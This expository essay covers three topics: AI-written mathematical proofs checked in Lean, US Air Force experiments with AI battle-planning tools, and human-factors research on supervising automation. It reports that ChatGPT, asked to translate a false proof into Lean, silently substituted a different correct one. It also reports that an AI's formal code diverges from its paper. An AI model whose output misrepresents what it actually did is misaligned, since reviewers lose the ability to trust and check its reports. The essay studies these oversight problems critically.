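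The idea took longer to reach a wider group. In July Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, in which he looked for the shortest route to these results with as little algebraic number theory as possible. He used AI tools for initial summaries of the arguments and explanations of some of the background. AI can therefore also help readers understand a proof faster, provided they then rework the argument.

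Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same experts could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent as much time looking for it. Nobody had a reason to do this until the model produced a claimed proof. She also warns that this success doesn't reflect all the times an AI's claimed proof was wrong, and that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people than to be right.

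### What a proof assistant checks

Proofs too long for this treatment existed before AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express reports that referees at a leading journal spent years on it and could not certify all of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines.

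A *proof assistant* is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language. The most prominent one in 2026 is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The user enters definitions, a theorem and its proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and previously checked results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and show that their sum is 2(a + b). If the user had mistakenly defined "even" as "divisible by four", an almost identical proof would be valid, because the sum of two multiples of four is also a multiple of four. Lean would accept it even though the theorem was not the one the user intended.

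People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, and look for gaps, because Lean lets an author postpone a step with the keyword "sorry" or add assumptions as new axioms. *Beyond the Library* (2026), for example, describes a 14,831-line formal version of the unit distance proof. It assumes two older theorems, which its authors compared by hand with the published sources. Someone who trusts Lean can check those two theorems, the definitions and the main statement, and leave the rest to Lean.

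Translating proofs into Lean used to be the bottleneck, but AI systems can now do much of this work, which is called *autoformalisation*. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic announced in September that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, which number theorists have studied for three decades, so nobody needs to read the 13 million lines to learn why the theorem is true. Sumner's port of Bun had the same advantage, because someone already understood the original.

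### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each since 2000. On 8 September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalisation. The paper claims that solutions can break down in finite time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the claim concerns a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. About ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

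A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the paper with the code and found that they contain different proofs (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). They introduce the problem with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A false proof of this fact factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation gives −1. They asked ChatGPT to translate this false proof into Lean. ChatGPT instead wrote a proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the original proof was wrong.

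The written proof and the Lean code also differ in the Navier-Stokes work, though nobody has shown the written proof to be wrong. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it requires a smoother input and proves less. The counts differ because the paper and the code bound the function by adding up different infinite series. For the effect of pressure, the code proves a different bound, which depends on an extra quantity, by a substantially different argument.

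Lean has checked the argument in the code, but the paper explains a different argument, which Lean has not checked. So neither is a satisfactory source for a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem holds. The formalisation verifies the proposal but does not make the paper's explanation more trustworthy.

Hansen does not think the problem is likely to be fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports his view that the code contains a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct and ask that it get the same peer review as any other paper. They also argue that, in general, faithfully translating mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This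 claim is about the worst case, so a careful team might still be able to match a particular paper to its code.

### The other claims of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one also invalidated the two that depended on it. According to the Indian Express, 300 of the remaining 719 main results had a Lean formalisation by mid-October. The other 419 had no machine-checked proof.

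OpenAI also claims a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about geometric shapes defined by equations. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had let him avoid a series of technical difficulties in his own work. He was glad to have it but did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Life.ru reported that mathematicians still had to check it.

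OpenAI announced its Yang-Mills claim on 26 October. Yang-Mills theory underlies the standard account of three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. They had checked that the code addressed the right problem, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as writing that they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. They released the manuscript in late November, after a month of criticism.

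Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that the result is half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory, and he argues that OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, called the proof a "very important milestone", though he expects the question of massless particles to take much longer. At the start of December, the theorem had been machine-checked and the manuscript was public, but the manuscript's own reviewers had not fully understood it, and the significance of the theorem was still disputed. Lean cannot settle that dispute, because the disagreement is about the choice of statement to prove.

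The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense". He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof, and the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

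Reading that draft at 20 pages a day, which would be fast, would take a mathematician 12,500 working days, or about 50 years. Yet Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the code within a day of its release. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. In late November, wider acceptance was still pending. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize.

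### How much a correct answer is worth

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to wider ends, and that continuing to optimise blindly for it alone is "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and an automated tool that reaches the solution too soon may stop other approaches from developing. In September, in remarks that Willison reproduces, Tao warned that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret.

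Tao used AI in his own work on the unit distance result, and at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer he urged colleagues to decide for themselves where it belongs in mathematics. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he told them, "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not". He expects proofs to go from scarce to overabundant, with results arriving faster than people can review them.

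The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes Gowers's related fear that fewer people will spend years acquiring deep expertise. The literature could then grow enormously within a decade or two, with no community left that truly understands it. GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found this unpleasant but was glad the problems were solved.

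Others find that AI makes their own research more productive. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. He describes himself as increasingly a conductor rather than the whole orchestra. He could judge the output because the work was routine and in his own field. Someone using the same tool in an unfamiliar field would be more like the designers in the attrition study, who handed in notebooks they could not explain.

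There is also a good case for accepting a correct answer before anyone understands it. Many theorems in number theory depend on assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge claims a proof of that too. If he is right, all of those theorems become unconditional, and the people who use them need to know only that the hypothesis is true. Kim's use of the Hodge result is similar. Mathematicians have also long relied on work that no one person has mastered. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a proponent of Lean, points out in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a paper may have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem, on colouring maps, although its 1976 proof relied on a computer to check many cases.

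These precedents are only partly comparable to proofs written by AI. In a paper with 20 authors, someone understands each part and can answer questions about it, but there may be no such person for parts of the Riemann draft. In the four-colour proof, people designed the argument and the computer checked cases. Tao and Kim can both be right, because mathematicians can apply a theorem once it has been verified, but they need to understand its method to adapt it to another problem, as Bloom and colleagues did.

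### Formal checking, exposition and committees

Formal checking is the only one of the three responses that keeps up with the speed of AI. It let outsiders gain confidence in 17 million lines within a day. It also helps people decide what to read. Despite his criticism, Woit accepts in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important in mathematics may be worth digging through, even if the paper is badly written. But formalising a proof does not automatically correct the prose. Lean would have rejected the argument with the sign error as written, but an AI might have repaired the error while translating the argument, as ChatGPT did with the factorisation, and left the manuscript wrong. It would be useful to add a map that links each lemma in a paper to the matching Lean theorem and lists the differences. AI can help with this too. When Bastounis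 and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare the lemma with the code, it found the m + 5 discrepancy in about three and a half minutes.

Human exposition gives people understanding, but it takes experts many hours. The unit distance proof was short, concerned a famous problem and had nine specialists willing to explain it. Assigning nine people to each of the 372 families of October manuscripts would take 3,348 people, and few of those results are likely to attract such a group. AI-written explanations could reduce the work. Within hours of the Yang-Mills code release, outside groups were using agents to write explanatory documents from it. But each such document is another proposal that someone has to check, and Alpöge's warning about his own summary shows that a machine-written account may be of little help even to the person who worked on the proof.

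Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its headline claims, but a committee of specialists can. The Yang-Mills committee did this for the pure theory. It defended the secrecy as a duty to check an important claim before distributing it, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so the delay mainly kept other experts from examining it. OpenAI also recruited mathematicians to check the unit distance proof, but it published that proof and their exposition with the announcement, so readers could test both. A committee is more useful if it works on public documents and states separately what it has checked and what it has understood.

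### Google's AI co-mathematician

All three responses begin after the AI has finished. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that involves the mathematician earlier. It is an interactive workbench for open-ended research, where AI agents help the user develop ideas, search the literature, explore examples by computer, prove theorems and build theory. OpenAI's model received the unit distance problem and returned a finished proof in one go, whereas a mathematician using the workbench can see references, calculations and partial arguments while still deciding what to prove. Each proposal can then be smaller, and what the user learns from one should reduce the time needed to understand the next.

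Zheng and colleagues report that in early tests the system helped researchers to solve open problems, find new directions and uncover references they had overlooked. It also set a record at the time by scoring 48 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The score reflects how many problems the system solves; it does not measure whether users follow the work better than they would with a finished proof.

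Mathematicians who are involved throughout may still fall behind. Bloom and colleagues limited GPT-5.5 Pro's contribution to their final proof to one lemma with a proof of a few lines, and they wrote every word of the paper themselves. Alpöge was also closely involved, steering the research towards the approach that worked and spending six weeks on it with Claude, but he writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". If a user falls behind at such a point, an interactive system will help only if the work pauses until the user has caught up.

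## Battle plans generated by AI in US Air Force experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been running experiments in Las Vegas in which software proposes plans to air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The software produces plans far faster than a crew can read them, and the managers have to choose a plan before the situation changes.

### How a staff builds a course of action

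A *course of action* is a plan for achieving a commander's goal. It sets out which forces act, in what order, by what route and with what support. Examples given by DVIDS, the US military's media service, include a long-range strike and moving aircraft to another base. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, explains there that one target can have many courses of action because a bomber may be able to approach from several directions. Each direction has its own risks and needs a different mix of reconnaissance, refuelling, cyber support and attacks on air defences.

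Staffs exist because no commander can keep track of all this alone. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes how each section of a headquarters follows one part of the situation, such as intelligence or logistics, and maintains a running estimate that turns raw information into a judgement the commander can use. The sections then have to reconcile these parts. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, says he might need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link, and that finding all of these together is very slow.

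With the slow method, planners come to understand the plan as they build it. Whoever fitted the refuelling tanker into the plan knows why the tanker is there and what will go wrong if it turns back. A crew that receives a finished plan has to work this out afterwards.

### The experiments from 2025 to 2026

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions and develops software for a few of them at a time in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military coding team build the tools alongside battle managers, who try them in a simulated battle.

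The first DASH, in April 2025, dealt with the early step of deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a military team took part. US and Canadian battle managers ran one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), average decision time fell seven-fold, and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions as people, with about the same error rate. The battle managers always used the tools second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

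In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. Six companies and a military team wrote tools that gave the battle manager a ranked list, often with reasons. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, again with about the same accuracy.

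In DASH 3, that September, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. With the best tool, 97 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid, meaning roughly that they could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

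Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each missile or jammer works, and people often forgot or misremembered them. By contrast, the company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

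The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The published accounts include no figures for the other tools or for the best human crew. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that well-prepared software can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners working on a kind of strike they have planned many times.

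In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in an experiment called MASH, with "multi-decision" added to the name. One tool suggested actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third added the supporting forces. In each simulation the three tools came from different developers, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members joined the crews. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions, although analysis was still under way.

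Linking the tools also lets errors build up from one step to the next, as in Ruth's chain of schedules. A crew that looks only at the finished plan may struggle to tell which tool caused a fault.

The next DASH took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), and press coverage followed in September. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Ohlund says the experiment focused on game theory, with ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. A high share of viable plans is less informative on such problems, because a workable plan can still be a poor choice. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's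 cognitive resources, but gives no figures for workload, speed or validity.

Nearly all these results come from officers who run the programme or from its public affairs staff. The tools were prototypes built in about two weeks, and Ohlund said after DASH 3 that none of them was ready for operational use.

### What the speed claims compare

The published claims range from five or six times faster to 400 times faster. Most of the difference comes from what each one measures.

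| Claim | Experiment | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-fold | DASH 1 | Average decision time of people with tools and people without |
| 400 times | DASH 2 | Plans per minute from software and from a human staff |
| Sixteen-fold | DASH 2 | Time to make a recommendation, with no human baseline given |
| Up to 90 per cent faster | DASH 3 | Time to generate a plan, by software and by traditional methods |
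| Five or six times | MASH | Taskings a crew completed in about an hour, with and without the tool |

The 400-fold figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is one plan every 320 seconds for people and one every 0.8 seconds for the software, a 400-fold difference. Measured by the time to produce the whole set, the software was 120 times faster (eight seconds against 960). The general called these plans courses of action, but according to the official account, the DASH 2 task was the narrower one of matching weapons to targets.

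Ohlund gave the sixteen-fold figure for the same experiment. At that ratio, if the software took ten seconds, people would have taken 160 seconds, far less than the roughly ten minutes one battle manager reported for the manual process. Ohlund may have averaged over many problems or timed a different part of the work. Without the baseline, nobody can reconcile his figure with the 400-fold one.

"Up to 90 per cent faster" most likely means 90 per cent less time, which would cut 19 minutes to just under two. But Ohlund also said the software took less than a minute, a reduction of about 95 per cent, so he probably did not calculate the 90 per cent by comparing that time with the 19 minutes.

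The seven-fold claim and the MASH figure are the most relevant to keeping pace, because they include the person's part of the work. The MASH figure comes from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six with the tool. The team had also had a week of practice, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

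Even so, at five or six taskings in that time, the crew still took about ten minutes on each. If the MASH tools generated a plan in a minute, as in DASH 3, making them ten times faster would save the crew less than a minute per tasking. The crew presumably spent the rest of the ten minutes entering the problem and reading, choosing and correcting plans, though nobody has published a breakdown. To speed up the team much further, developers would have to shorten those steps or let the crew skip them.

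### Three hundred options per problem

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a battle manager would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output. In one hour, the manager could read only about three solutions per problem.

Nobody intended a person to read all 300 plans. Many may be minor variations, such as the same missile launched from a different aircraft, and a commander needs only one or two good plans. Ohlund argues that exploring many options and carrying out only a few keeps alternatives open as the situation develops. A human team that thinks of three plans also leaves hundreds of possibilities unexamined, which people don't usually worry about.

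But the software now does most of the choosing. The DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Commander's intent is broad written guidance, so someone has to turn it into priorities that a program can apply. Suppose a tool scores each option from 0 to 10 on the chance of destroying the target, on speed and on the safety of friendly aircraft. Option A scores 9, 8 and 3, and option B scores 7, 5 and 9. With equal weights, B wins by 21 to 20. If speed counts double, A wins by 28 to 26. A battle manager who sees A at the top may not realise that the software has put saving a few minutes ahead of the safety of the aircraft, or that the commander would have chosen B. Ruth left the same kind of decision to her scheduling system when she asked for "as little disruption as possible".

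Filtering hides more than ranking does, because a ranked list still includes the rejected options further down, while a filter removes them. For example, the software may remove an option because it calculates that an aircraft lacks the fuel to get home. The battle manager then has no reason to ask about that option, just as Ruth had no reason to ask about the schedules her system dropped.

A long list is most useful when it includes something the person would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a closer look at something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane such as the RC-135, but a space-based sensor might do the job without putting the plane in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The tool helps him most where his mental model is least complete, which is also where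 he is least able to notice a bad suggestion.

Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general. He wants computers to consider every possible combination so that commanders receive the best "menu of decisions". The general would then choose from a handful of plans that a battle manager had picked from the top of a list ranked by software. The general would have little control unless someone in this process knew which qualities the software ranked highly.

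### Plans that would not work

After DASH 2, General Claude warned that the faster plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors he described were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes some options as "bad or nonsensical". The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. He said that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to confirm that plans were viable.

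His warning is compatible with the official finding that software and people made errors at similar rates, because people also produce plans that fail. Even at equal error rates, the reviewer has many more bad plans to find when software generates many more options. Ohlund said that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that one fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 options would be bad. A human team that produced ten options at the same error rate would have three bad ones, and would probably remember how it had arrived at them.

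The single fix is also a good argument for the software, because one correction improves every later recommendation, whereas correcting one battle manager does not help the others. But until someone finds the fault, the tool can repeat it across many options. If all 300 options ignore cloud cover, comparing them will not reveal the problem, and their agreement may even reassure the reader.

After DASH 3, Ohlund said that his team had not observed any hallucinations. The organisers had monitored the outputs, and the tools used a data set that people had checked, which is a well-established way to reduce invented answers. But a plan can fail without containing anything invented. DVIDS defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Read literally, that definition would include the 3 per cent of the best tool's plans that were not viable, so Ohlund must have meant something narrower.

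DASH 3 was also a weak test of the weather errors General Claude had described, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A tool that ignored the effect of cloud on a sensor could still do well.

Taken at face value, the DASH 3 results still support accepting the best tool's plans without reading them. A crew that did so would get about three unworkable plans in a hundred, compared with 52 if it wrote its own. A reviewer who rejected good plans out of misplaced confidence would make the results worse. The argument is strongest when the data are clean, the plan needs no changes and any workable plan will do. It is weaker when a tanker turns back halfway through and the crew has to know which parts of the plan depended on it.

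### What the operators understood

The published accounts do not report whether operators could explain the plans they chose, how many bad plans they caught, or whether they could revise a plan when conditions changed. The 711th Human Performance Wing, the laboratory's human-factors unit, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, so the Air Force may know more than it has released.

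Individual comments suggest that some operators did engage with the plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic but came to see some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that she could build on, which implies that she saw what was missing. She also said that her trust had grown. That is a good sign if the tool deserves it, but operators would also seem more trusting if they had merely stopped checking the plans. To find out which is happening, the organisers could plant unworkable plans among the good ones and count how many the crews rejected.

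Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment of this kind on a simpler task. They recruited 90 people online for each of two phases and asked them to decide whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Each participant judged ten landings, using six charts of the proposed trajectory. For each landing, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The AI was a script, so the researchers could control when it was wrong.

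One third of the participants saw only the trajectory. Another third first saw the conditions around the landing, including dust storms and the positions of navigation satellites. The final third saw the same conditions and also answered questions about them. The researchers were testing whether this background improved situation awareness.

In the first phase, the AI was always right. Before people saw its recommendation, their own choices matched it in roughly 60 to 85 per cent of cases if they lacked the background, and in 80 to 95 per cent if they had it. Afterwards, all groups agreed with the AI about 90 per cent of the time, so the final decisions alone would not have shown that the background made a difference. Similarly, if a battle crew gets good results because its tool is good, those results might not show how well the crew would choose without it.

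Knowing more about the conditions mattered in the second phase, when the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather. When the AI was wrong, people with this knowledge were less likely to follow it. Their agreement fell towards 40 per cent, so the knowledge reduced overreliance but did not remove it. Marking each trajectory chart as good, bad or doubtful had no statistically significant effect in either phase. These results suggest that a view of the weather, fuel and threats may be more useful to a battle manager than a longer explanation of the plan.

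But the Mars task was much easier than planning a battle. Participants had no time limit, saw one proposal at a time and needed no expertise. The sample was also small, with only about 15 people in each combination of conditions. Those who saw the background reported more effort and mental demand. In DASH 3, operators under pressure forgot much of what they had read beforehand, so they might skim or ignore extra background. It is unclear from the Mars experiment how much of the benefit would remain with three minutes per problem.

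War on the Rocks warns that an enemy could also use decoys and false signals to corrupt the information on which the software bases its plans, without touching the software itself. If the battle manager's screen draws on the same data, the battle manager will share the software's mistake and agree with its plan. Catching the mistake would take an independent source, such as a pilot's report, and someone with the time and experience to notice that it conflicts with the data.

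The same commentary argues that AI should let headquarters become smaller by cutting people who produce information and keeping those with the expertise to challenge it. But officers have traditionally acquired some of that expertise by producing plans themselves. A staff that stops producing plans may also be unable to plan when the network fails.

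## Pilots and operators who supervise automation

People were supervising computers that controlled process plants and airliners decades before any staff had an AI planner. Human-factors researchers have therefore had decades to study whether people can take over work that a machine normally does.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Automating a plant can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued this in *Ironies of Automation*. She drew on existing studies, mostly of process plants and flight decks, and did not run an experiment.

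A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator gets the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually the operator also has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But when the automation fails, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator takes over when the job is hardest and needs more skill than usual.

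Automation also removes the practice that maintains this skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may control the process like a beginner when they take over. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy.

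Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves. They acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than a list of readings. An operator who has to act quickly after hours of passive supervision has little of this knowledge and must decide on minimal information.

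Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so telling operators to watch more carefully does not solve the problem. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

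Bainbridge's point about checking decisions applies most directly to AI proposals. A computer can decide faster than an operator and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a weak basis for overruling it, so Bainbridge calls the operator's task impossible.

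She concludes that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For Ruth, the rate would be one schedule every ten minutes. An operator also needs to follow the method so that, when she disagrees with a decision, she can trace it back to the step where the disagreement starts. A slower system that still gave Ruth only finished schedules would meet the requirement for rate but not the one for method.

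Her other remedies are more practical. A plant that is cheap to stop should shut itself down when it fails. Operators could control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

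Bainbridge's review also includes evidence that automation can help people think. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported less planning in bad weather, which the autopilot was presumably handling, but more planning when the aircraft had an emergency. The autopilot seems to have freed them to think about the emergency. But an aid saves effort only if people can leave some of the work to it. In another study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

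### Four minutes on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators later recovered the flight recorders and reconstructed the last minutes.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots remain. |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the probes that measure airspeed. One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
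| 02:10:51 | The stall warning, which had sounded briefly at first, starts again and continues for almost a minute. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft has stalled and is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot mostly kept the nose raised. The autopilot disconnected 46 seconds before the continuous warning began and 4 minutes 23 seconds before the impact.

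The crew had lost reliable speed readings, but the engines and controls still worked, and the probes cleared within about a minute. The investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only the speed readings, and that they never identified the stall. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Bainbridge had described this combination, in which people need a rarely used skill and a current picture of the situation at the same time.

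The aircraft also made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening. Its computers treated speed readings below a threshold as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back. The captain had missed the first minute and a half, and his colleagues could not explain the situation to him, so the three had no shared mental model.

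One accident cannot show how often automation leaves a crew this helpless. Other crews lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. The accident does show that a few minutes may be of little use to people who have the wrong explanation, because they interpret each new reading in light of that explanation.

### Mode confusion

The co-pilots also had to deal with a change of mode. In normal operation, the A330's computers prevent the pilot from stalling the plane. When the speed readings became unreliable, the computers switched to a mode without this protection. *Mode confusion* occurs when a person believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another, so an action has an effect the person does not expect.

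Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error. The crew may have entered the number for a 3.3-degree descent while in the mode where it set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 820 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

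In 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214 expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed on the approach to San Francisco. The autothrottle was in a mode that did not do so, and the aircraft slowed until it hit the sea wall short of the runway. The automation could surprise the crew even while working exactly as designed.

For this reason, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human-factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Ruth could make a similar mistake if her system had one setting for drafting schedules and another for carrying them out. She might type "try the vans on Tuesday" to see a draft and find that the system had booked the vans.

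### What happened to understanding in a navigation task

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether supervising automation weakens awareness, as accidents can suggest, by varying the amount of supervision while keeping the task the same. They used a navigation task and an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by people. At one extreme, participants made the decisions alone. At intermediate levels, the system made suggestions, acted once the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. At the other extreme, the system decided by itself.

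Then the expert system failed and participants had to decide without it. Those who had been more aware of the situation recovered faster and took less time to decide. Automation mainly made participants worse at understanding what the relevant information meant, though they could still perceive it. More automation did not reduce the workload they reported.

Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss mostly to a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to relate each fact to the decision, but when they watch a system choose, they can see the same facts without connecting them. This would explain why the amount of control mattered, and why giving people the same display as the computer may not be enough.

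### Four functions that a machine can take over

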